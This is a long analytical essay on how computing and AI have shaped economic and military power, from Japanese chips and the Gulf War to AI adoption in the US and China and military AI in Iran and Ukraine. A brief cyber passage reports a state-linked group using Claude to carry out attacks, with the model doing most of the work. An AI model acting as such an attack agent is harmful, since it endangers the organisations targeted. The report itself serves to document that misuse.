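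### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

The American chip industry regained its lead over Japan's in 1993, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. American factories had raised their share of usable chips from 60 to 84 per cent between 1986 and 1991, while Japanese factories went from 75 to 93 per cent. But Langlois and Steinmueller think a shift in demand mattered more. Personal computers needed microprocessors, which depend more on design than on cheap production. Microprocessors and related chips grew from 17 per cent of world chip sales in 1988 to 26 per cent in 1994, when Japanese companies made only 29 per cent of them. Intel and others had specialised in these chips partly because Japanese competition had driven them out of memory chips.

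American trade policy may have helped. In 1986 Japan signed an agreement that set goals for foreign companies' share of its chip market and discouraged exports at very low prices. An executive at National Semiconductor told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that most of the big American companies would have gone out of business without the agreement. However, the policy protected his own company, and American companies did not win back the DRAM market under the agreement.

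Jeffrey Ding argues that memory chips mattered less than the use of computers across the economy. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), Ding said that Japan's total factor productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. In his account, Japan computerised more slowly because it trained too few software engineers. American universities could set up computer science courses without waiting for a central decision, and the United States also attracted foreign students and engineers. *Academic Entrepreneurship* reports that professors in Japan's older engineering departments could resist giving up student places to computer science.

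There is good evidence that Japan was weak in software. *Going Soft* (Arora, Branstetter and Drev, 2010) studied patents and companies from 1983 to 2004 and found that innovation in information technology increasingly depended on software, and that Japanese firms fell behind most in the branches that used software most. But these firms made information technology, while Ding's theory is about the banks, shops and factories that used it. A weak software industry is only indirect evidence about those users.

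Japan's failure is also consistent with the leading-sector theory. Japan lost its overall lead in chips after less than a decade, and American companies dominated microprocessors and packaged software. Both theories therefore imply an American advantage from the mid-1990s.

Japan's stall also began too early for computers to have caused it. American productivity growth did not speed up until 1996, but share prices in Tokyo fell by more than 60 per cent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and land prices followed. Banks kept lending to companies that could not repay, and many healthier companies paid off debt instead of investing.

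Demography explains much of Japan's later decline relative to the United States. Japan's working-age population began to shrink in the mid-1990s, while America's kept growing. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that output per working-age adult grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States between 1998 and 2019. The crash and the shrinking workforce thus account for most of Japan's relative decline in total output. Ding's explanation is more useful for the narrower question of why Japan never closed the remaining gap in productivity.

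Even if Japan had closed the gap with the United States, it would not have become the stronger power. It had about half as many people, so it needed about twice the output per person to match American GDP. Its governments also kept military spending near 1 per cent of output for decades and relied on the United States for protection, so Japan did not turn its wealth into military power as Kissinger had feared.

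### Soviet computers without customers

The Soviet Union had talented computer designers from the start. By 1951 Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv was running one of the first stored-program computers in continental Europe. Lebedev's BESM-6 of the late 1960s performed about a million operations a second, a respectable speed by Western standards. But Soviet institutes designed many incompatible machines, factories built few of each, and programmers had to write separate software for each design.

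In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964. The copies could run IBM's large library of programs, and they gave the country a common standard. The Soviet computer designer Sergei Lebedev opposed the decision. Soviet engineers now had to wait for each American design before they could copy it, and they had neither IBM's component suppliers nor its service staff. When the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the next generation.

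Weak civilian demand was probably the bigger problem. Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting the production plan, and installing a computer interrupted production. Accurate records could also expose the spare materials that managers hid in case of shortages. Managers who ignored computers did not lose customers to competitors. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy, but ministries did not want to share their data, and in 1970 the leadership declined to pay for the full scheme. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had perhaps a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans had tens of millions.

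Heavy military spending, the fall in oil prices in the 1980s and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms explain the Soviet collapse better than the failure to computerise does. Ding told Schneider and Hauser that this failure led to stagnant productivity and ultimately to the collapse, but the dates do not fit, because Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1960s and the country dissolved five years before the American productivity revival. When the Soviet Union dissolved, computing was adding only about half a percentage point a year to American growth, so the Soviet economy could not have lost much more than that by lacking it.

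### Military customers and precision weapons

The American armed forces used computers long before the economy gained much from them. The army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, to calculate firing tables for artillery. From 1958 the air force's SAGE system connected radar stations to IBM computers, and IBM later used what it had learned in airline reservation systems.

In 1963 military equipment used 47 per cent of American transistors by value. Langlois and Steinmueller argue that these orders helped the industry more than government research money did. Companies made the major breakthroughs in transistors privately, with military buyers in mind, and the armed forces were willing to buy from new firms. By 1974 government purchases had fallen to 16 per cent of integrated circuit output. Civilian chips moved ahead of military ones, and a Pentagon programme to close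 the gap failed.

Precision weapons are slightly older than the microprocessor. In 1968 American aircraft in Vietnam began dropping laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light on the target. For years pilots had failed to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam with ordinary bombs. In May 1972 they brought it down in one raid with laser-guided bombs.

Later in the 1970s Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, wanted to use electronics to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops. They backed stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and satellite navigation. Under Assault Breaker, a programme that began in 1978, an aircraft's radar would find tank columns far behind the front and missiles would scatter self-guiding bomblets over them. Small, cheap processors made it practical to put more computing power into aircraft and missiles.

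Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff from 1977 to 1984, took these plans seriously. In May 1984 he warned in the army's newspaper that precision weapons would make conventional forces many times more destructive, with effects close to those of nuclear weapons. He wanted the Soviet Union to invest more in advanced technology, but the leadership removed him that September.

Ogarkov also saw the connection with civilian computing. The American journalist Leslie Gelb recalled him saying in 1983 that American children played with computers while some offices in his own ministry had none. According to Gelb, Ogarkov doubted that the Soviet Union could catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one. Gelb published this only in 1992, so hindsight may have affected his account. But Ogarkov's own article came out when Assault Breaker had produced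 successful tests but no working system, so he understood the idea well before the United States could use it.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States and its allies bombed Iraqi forces for 43 days from 17 January 1991, and their main ground attack took only the last 100 hours. Iraq had 43 divisions in the area, many of them well below full strength. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, puts the coalition at 795,000 troops and its losses at 240 dead. American Heritage counts 147 Americans killed in action. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the most accurate published forecast had predicted three times as many casualties.

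Television viewers had watched missiles fly through windows, and most observers concluded that technology was now decisive. Malkasian writes that Russia and China drew the same conclusion from the war and gradually began to adapt their forces.

Most of the bombs, however, were unguided. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the American Congress, counts 227,165 bombs and missiles that American forces used in the air campaign. Guided weapons made up 7.6 per cent of them and 84 per cent of the cost. (Elsewhere the report gives a ratio of one guided weapon to 19 unguided ones, or 5 per cent.) An unguided bomb cost about $650 on average and a laser-guided one about $30,000. The 251 F-16s, the most numerous attack aircraft in the report, could not deliver laser-guided bombs, and cloud, smoke and dust often hid targets from the aircraft that could.

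GAO also found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had exaggerated how well the weapons performed. The F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 41 to 60 per cent of its bombs, not the 80 per cent that the air force had reported. The coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided weapons and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it fully destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the agency for giving the impression that advanced weapons were no better than older, cheaper ones. The data cannot show whether they were better, because the coalition used both kinds on many targets and the armed forces often did not check the damage after each strike.

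### Biddle's case for Iraqi mistakes

The military analyst Stephen Biddle thought that neither American technology nor Iraqi weakness could by itself explain such low losses. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but the better divisions fought back with at least 600 tanks. American technology was also uneven. Two Marine divisions fought mainly with tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer of them than the army lost of its modern tanks.

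Biddle's main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, which began on 26 February in a sandstorm. An American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, and destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the sand showed the Americans where the tanks were and did not stop shells. Their forward observers also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their tanks, so when the first shells landed, many assumed it was an air raid and stayed under cover.

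About 70 American vehicles took part in the battle. The American army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, recreated it in a computer simulation and changed one condition at a time.

| Iraqi mistakes | American forces | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
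| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both | Modern equipment, but a badly spread-out formation | More than 25 |

With thermal sights, American gunners could see exposed tanks through the sandstorm, but not tanks properly dug in below ground. Biddle concludes that an army's mistakes do it far more harm against advanced technology than they did against older weapons. Advanced technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but has much less effect on the outcome of a war between two skilled ones.

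The simulation supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. It covers one battle on flat desert, and it cannot reproduce how frightened crews behave. Biddle also cites exercises in California, where a force with simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat visiting American units with modern ones. But the home force trained there all year and knew the ground. He attributes the Marines' success to Iraqi mistakes so varied that different weapons could exploit different ones. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove.

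His argument still explains more than technology alone does. In the simulation, better Iraqi soldiers raised American losses about as much as worse American equipment did. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that Chinese military writers mostly missed this. They noted the need for better personnel, but mainly concluded that their services had to learn to operate together in high-technology war.

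### How long computing took to affect power

The first microprocessor appeared 20 years before the Gulf War and 25 years before the American productivity revival. The military's lead over the economy looks longer if the count starts with ENIAC, which the army used about half a century before the revival. But general military use came long after first use. Laser-guided bombs entered combat in 1968, yet guided weapons were still less than a tenth of what American aircraft dropped in the Gulf War 23 years later. Their share reached about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after cheaper satellite-guided bombs had become available.

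Computers gave the United States a modest economic lead over Japan, but only after Japan's economy had stalled. They had also given it a large military lead by 1991, but the Americans had developed that lead for a war with the Soviet Union, which dissolved ten months after the fighting in Kuwait ended.

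## AI in the American and Chinese economies since 2022

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on generative AI (software that produces text, computer code or images on request). By the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent of employed American adults were using generative AI for their jobs. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022, but more than half of the improvement came from investment and from working existing equipment and staff harder. In China a similar share of people use generative AI, and factories install far more robots than American ones do. This makes it hard to defend the general form of Jeffrey Ding's 2023 claim that China is poor at spreading technology.

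### Three starting dates for AI

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares AI with earlier technologies by dating a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard for each. For AI, the breakthrough is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that led many researchers to turn to neural networks. The first usable product is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, and the mass standard is ChatGPT. For the personal computer, the three events are the microprocessor (1971), the first mass-market machines (1977) and the IBM PC (1981).

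| Clock starts at | AI: years to reach 45% of workers | Personal computer: years to reach 46% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 13.5 (from 2012) | 22 (from 1971) |
| First usable product | 7 (from 2019) | 16 (from 1977) |
| Mass standard | 3.5 (from 2022) | 12 (from 1981) |

AI therefore spread about 1.6 times as fast as the personal computer when measured from the breakthrough, and more than three times as fast when measured from the mass standard. In years elapsed, however, AI is now where the computer was in 1984 or 1985, whether the computer's start is dated to 1971, 1977 or 1981 and AI's to the matching milestone. In 1984, 25 per cent of employed Americans used a computer at work, and the productivity revival began 12 years later.

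The choice of start date matters more in a comparison with the internet, which 42 per cent of American workers were using by 2001, six years after it opened to commerce. AI spread slightly more slowly than the internet if measured from 2019, and almost twice as fast if measured from 2022. The later date is probably the fairer match, because researchers had been using the internet's predecessors since 1969, so its commercial opening was closer to a mass launch than to a first product.

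GPT-2 is also a doubtful first product, because it could continue a paragraph in plausible English but few people could have done any of their work with it. Starting in 2012 is a problem because millions of people used AI in translation and image search long before ChatGPT, while the surveys count only generative AI. Esposito and Zhang's date for electricity is even odder. They count from the Niagara transmission line of 1896 and find that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later, although manufacturers had begun using motors in 1883.

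### Why surveys give 18, 41 or 78 per cent

The figure for workers comes from a quarterly online survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that use of generative AI at work rose from 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that Gallup also found an increase, but that another group of researchers found a recent fall in use at work.

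American firms report much lower AI use than workers do. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Until November 2025 it asked about use in "producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 10 per cent in October 2025. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting, and the share rose from 17 per cent to 24 per cent by October 2026. The change of wording alone more than doubled the figure for manufacturing, so the two series cannot be treated as one.

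Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. The new wording may cause another break in the data. The 24 per cent figure predates the change.

Near the end of 2025, three American surveys estimated that 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI, and 78 per cent of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, explains that the figures differ because the surveys measured different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but provide only 27 per cent of the jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of firms but provide 56 per cent of the jobs. Larger firms also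 use AI more. By October 2026, about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 per cent of those with five to nine.

Weighting firms by employment gives a better idea of how much of the economy AI could affect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI at the turn of 2026, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The 78 per cent figure is an upper limit on access to AI, since people can work for a company that uses AI without using it themselves.

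### How deeply workers and firms use AI

Most people who use AI at work use it lightly. In November 2025 only 12 per cent of American workers had used it every day in the previous week, less than a third of those who used it at all. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of an hour and a half a week. Among American firms that had adopted AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions.

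Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but use exceeded 70 per cent in only one occupation in six. It did not exceed 70 per cent for any task.

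Workers doing the same task also differed greatly in whether they used AI for it. Differences between tasks explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in use, and adding differences between workers raised this to 44 per cent. Age, education, race and sex explained little of the differences between workers. Those who had used AI for at least six months used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users (the average worker did 4.7 tasks). Some of these experienced users were probably keener on AI from the start. But workers also used AI more for a given task when their other tasks were ones that many people did with AI, which suggests that experience carries over between tasks. If so, existing users will use AI for more of their tasks even if few new workers take it up.

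The time AI saves workers gives a rough idea of its effect on output. Workers' own estimates in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, imply that AI saved 1.6 per cent of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent a year later. If workers had used all the additional time saved for equally valuable work, AI would have added about half a percentage point to that year's growth in output per hour. But they may have used some of it for breaks, or overestimated the savings.

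Workers' estimates can also miss AI that runs inside a company's software without an employee typing each request. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of how customers used its own AI model, Claude, found that businesses that connected Claude to their programs handed over whole tasks in 77 per cent of cases, compared with about half for people using the chatbot. The report also found that complex uses depended on giving the model the right background information. Some firms may have to pay to reorganise their data first, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to gain fully from electric motors.

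### American productivity since 2023

American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has been a little faster over the longer period since 2023. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco analysis, Li (2026) compares growth since 2023 with that of two earlier periods.

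| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% a year | 2% a year |
| 2005–22 | 1.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

Output per hour grew one percentage point faster after 2022 than before, but total factor productivity accounted for only 0.2 points of the difference. Li attributes 1.3 points of the recent 2.5 per cent growth to capital investment and heavier use of capital and labour, nearly double their earlier contribution. Companies can get more from existing machines and staff during a busy period, but they cannot keep using them more intensively for decades.

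AI caused part of the investment. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025, up from $109 billion in 2024, and companies built many data centres. AI may therefore have raised American productivity first by attracting investment, and only slightly so far by improving how people work. Total factor productivity could also be low because some investment in new systems goes unrecorded, as in the productivity J-curve, but that would not show how much those systems will eventually earn.

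AI cannot have started the acceleration. Li measures it from the first quarter of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and in September of that year fewer than 4 per cent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services. AI may have contributed later, so Li compared industries and found that those adopting it fastest did not, as a group, contribute more to national productivity growth in 2024–25 than in 2006–19. Professional services contributed more, but information, finance and education did not.

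More recent figures for the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, are more encouraging. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. The sector's output per worker had already been growing by 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, so the latest gain is about six percentage points above its usual rate.

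The information sector employs only 1.8 per cent of American workers but produces perhaps 5 or 6 per cent of national output, so six additional points of growth there would add roughly 0.3 points to national growth. That is a sizeable contribution from such a small sector, but the estimate rests on one year of data, and some of the gain may have come from selling more data-centre capacity or cutting staff. It does not necessarily contradict Li's result, which covers an earlier period.

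Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. That is close to the figure implied by workers' time savings, and to what computers, software and communication equipment together contributed to American growth in the early 1990s, before growth revived.

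The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the model put the chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at 57 per cent based on output per hour, but only 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. When the bank's economists ran the model on data ending in 1997, output per hour again gave the more optimistic result, and a boom followed. The 1990s are a single case, so they are weak support for a forecast, but they show that total factor productivity can look unimpressive early in a real surge.

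### Ding's diffusion deficit

Ding argued in a 2023 paper that China was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Schneider writes in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that, in Ding's view, China "fares much worse in diffusion capacity than mainstream narratives imply". Ding divided the indicators in a global innovation index for 2020 into innovation and diffusion, which included the use of information technology and links between universities and industry. China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and 47th for diffusion. If he was right, China could build AI models as good as America's and still gain less from them.

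By late 2025, working-age adults in China may have been about as likely to use generative AI as those in the United States. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government-backed body, counted 249 million users in December 2024 and 602 million a year later, or 43 per cent of the population. In November 2025 about half of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work. The Chinese percentage may be lower only because it covers the whole population, including small children and the very old.

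Microsoft, by contrast, estimates that about 28 per cent of working-age people in the United States and 16 per cent in China were using AI in late 2025. It starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for use it cannot observe, so it probably undercounts people in China, where most users choose domestic chatbots. The Chinese count is probably too high, because it may count anyone who has tried a chatbot as a user. Anthropic's country comparisons do not help, because the company does not offer Claude in China.

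Figures on Chinese firms are scarcer and harder to compare. In a 2024 survey of managers by the American software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of Americans. But 24 per cent of the Americans said they had fully implemented it, compared with 19 per cent of the Chinese. In January 2026 China's industry ministry said that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers used AI. About 12 per cent of American manufacturers used it at the end of 2025, but most American manufacturers are small. Among large American firms in all industries, about 30 per cent used AI early in 2026, so there may be no gap between the two countries' larger firms.

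China's government has also made diffusion an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan with a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Such a target encourages organisations to adopt AI, but also to report adoption when little has changed.

### Robots and open-weight models

Industrial robots are the best evidence against the view that China has a general diffusion deficit. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined and almost nine times the 34,000 in the United States. China had about two million in operation, and Chinese manufacturers supplied more than half of the new ones.

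China's lead in industrial robots is less clear relative to the size of its workforce. For 2023 the International Federation of Robotics reported 470 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in China and 295 in the United States. The Chinese figure implies a manufacturing workforce of under 40 million, but China's economic census counts more than 100 million. Using the census count, China would have fewer than 200 robots per 10,000 workers, which would put it behind the United States. Most industrial robots also repeat programmed movements without much AI, so their adoption shows that Chinese factories can absorb new machinery, but not that Chinese offices will reorganise around AI.

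Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that others can download, run and adapt it. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model this way in January 2025, and Alibaba has published a large family of models called Qwen. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models, slightly more than American developers, according to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

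Open-weight models make AI cheaper for Chinese firms, which can run them on their own computers and adapt them to their own data. Foreign firms can do the same, so publishing a model does little to give China a lasting lead. Firms with engineers who can fit the model to a particular business will gain most. Download counts don't measure the supply of such engineers, which is central to Ding's theory.

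His claim was therefore too broad, or has become so since 2020. Chinese consumers and factories adopt new technology quickly. China may still lag in business software and in ordinary service companies, where much of the American gain from computers appeared after 1995, but no survey has measured the depth of AI use there in the way Bick and colleagues have for American workers.

China's output per worker is well under half the American level, even after adjusting for price differences, so its firms have more to gain than American firms from existing technology of every kind. Official statistics do not show AI helping China catch up faster. They put its economic growth at 5 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, and China was already growing faster than the United States decades before ChatGPT.

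## AI in armed forces since 2022

In 2026 American forces used AI to help strike more than 13,000 targets in a 38-day war with Iran. In Ukraine, AI steers some cheap drones over the last few hundred metres to the target, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. More than half of American military personnel have tried generative AI on an official platform that opened in December 2025. The American military has been much slower to buy and use autonomous drones, partly because of its own rules and partly because American industry lacks the parts and factories.

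### Maven and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The main product is now the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes how an officer uses it to attack a target:

1. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources.
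2. Image-recognition software draws a box around each possible target, and an analyst checks it.
3. The system ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The officer picks one, sends the order and watches the result.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023–24, about 20 people choosing targets for an army corps performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon has since added language models, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, summarise intelligence reports and draft plans.

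The official platform, GenAI.mil, offers commercial chatbots, mainly for office work. The May 2026 figures below come from the *Written Statement for the Record* that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), gave Congress. The September figures come from Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

| Date | Maven Smart System users | GenAI.mil users |
|---|---|---|
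| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Not yet open |
| May 2026 | More than 50,000 | 1.2 million |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | 1.7 million |

About half a million of the Pentagon's three million personnel (17 per cent) use generative AI nearly every day, compared with 12 per cent of all American workers in late 2025. The Pentagon's counts are rough. Two days after an official gave a total of 1.7 million users, Graham (2026) reported another official's figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

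On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Under it, officials must bring new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive the department's rules, but not laws.

### The air war against Iran

The war lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. On one day, its users used about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

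Maven almost certainly made targeting faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official's estimate that image recognition let staff process 1,000 targets a day instead of fewer than 100, and that Anthropic's Claude raised this to 5,000. But American forces struck about 340 targets a day on average, so the supply of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets, rather than the speed of analysis, probably limited strikes after the first days. Stanley later said the war had shown the need to plan operations around a 90-day forecast of munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

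AI also does not fully account for the first day, because planners had probably listed many of those targets before the war. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 attack missions against Iraq in 43 days without such software. Most estimates of Maven's benefits come from the officials who run it or the company that sells it, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the system had achieved in Iran.

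On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 175 people, most of them students, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. It is unclear whether Maven helped choose the target, but analyzing intelligence faster does not prevent errors caused by outdated information.

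AI probably helped the United States bomb Iran faster, but the bombing did not achieve the American government's aims. When the defence analyst Paul Scharre published *Losing the War of the Future* in Foreign Affairs in June 2026, the Iranian government was still in power and still controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, and drones now cause most Russian casualties. Human pilots fly the vast majority of these drones by video link. Both sides jam radio signals, so some drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and others carry software that can finish the attack without the pilot.

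This software is known as terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and selects it as the target. If jamming cuts the link, the drone's computer recognises the vehicle in the camera image and steers the rest of the way, usually a few hundred metres but sometimes up to two kilometres. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies the equipment for about $300 a drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, gave Schneider similar figures and said that soldiers could learn to use the software in about 30 minutes. Elite pilots already hit their targets 70–75 per cent of the time without AI, so average pilots gain the most.

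If a drone costs $500 and 15 per cent of them reach a target, the army spends about $3,300 for each one that arrives. If a $300 guidance module raises the share to 75 per cent, that cost falls to about $1,070. These figures are the best evidence so far that AI has improved battlefield results, although they rest on estimates and interviews. Reaching a target is also easier than destroying it, and the precision of these strikes is still low.

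Terminal guidance has not replaced drone pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate their own attack, are still immature, and the head of The Fourth Law called them "overstated" in January 2026. Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, told Schneider that drones in a swarm must exchange signals, which an enemy can jam. Drones have affected the war mostly through their low price, their numbers and the skill of their pilots. Russian drones carry AI processors too, so Ukraine is unlikely to keep any lead for long.

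### Cyber operations and China's forces

Armed forces reveal much less about their cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. AI can clearly reduce the labour that such attacks need, but a state may still be unable to shut down an enemy's networks at will. Horowitz, speaking before the latest models appeared, told Schneider that important networks are well defended and that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was very hard to carry out. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were delaying some releases for fear that attackers would use them.

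China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have no battlefield record with AI, but they are buying it. Researchers at Georgetown University counted more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that used a model from DeepSeek. Chinese soldiers are reportedly also learning to deceive enemy AI and corrupt its data.

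An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that China's main advantage is its policy of military–civil fusion, which aims to move commercial technology into the armed forces quickly. But contracts and policies are weak evidence of how many Chinese units use AI, or how well they use it.

### What slows the American military

Steckler studied autonomous drones because they are among the hardest uses of AI to adopt. A small drone cannot carry a large computer, and the best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Data are also scarce. The self-driving taxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, whereas the manager of an army AI project said in 2024 that the army's data were unlabelled and "spread out all over the place".

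Congress decides what the armed services may buy and what they may retire. The air force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better suited to jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Lawmakers also protect old weapons that provide jobs, and they often pass short-term budgets that give manufacturers little reason to invest.

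**Procurement.** In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. It delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and their usual contracts. One office managed the Switchblade aircraft and another its munition. The Pentagon moved faster with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. It gave the small company SpektreWorks a $30 million contract for LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and American forces used the drone in combat less than a year later.

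The American army is acquiring about 50,000 drones, compared with Ukraine's four million a year. Chinese companies supply 90 per cent of the American commercial drone market, but the American government restricts Chinese parts in weapons, and the alternatives cost far more. The AI boom also delays some production. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes with data centres for the same engines.

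**Testing.** Federal law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions. In 2012 the navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, to meet an urgent request. The helicopter flew the next year, but tests and further development lasted until 2019. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. The cut may speed up approvals, but it makes soldiers more likely to get equipment they cannot trust.

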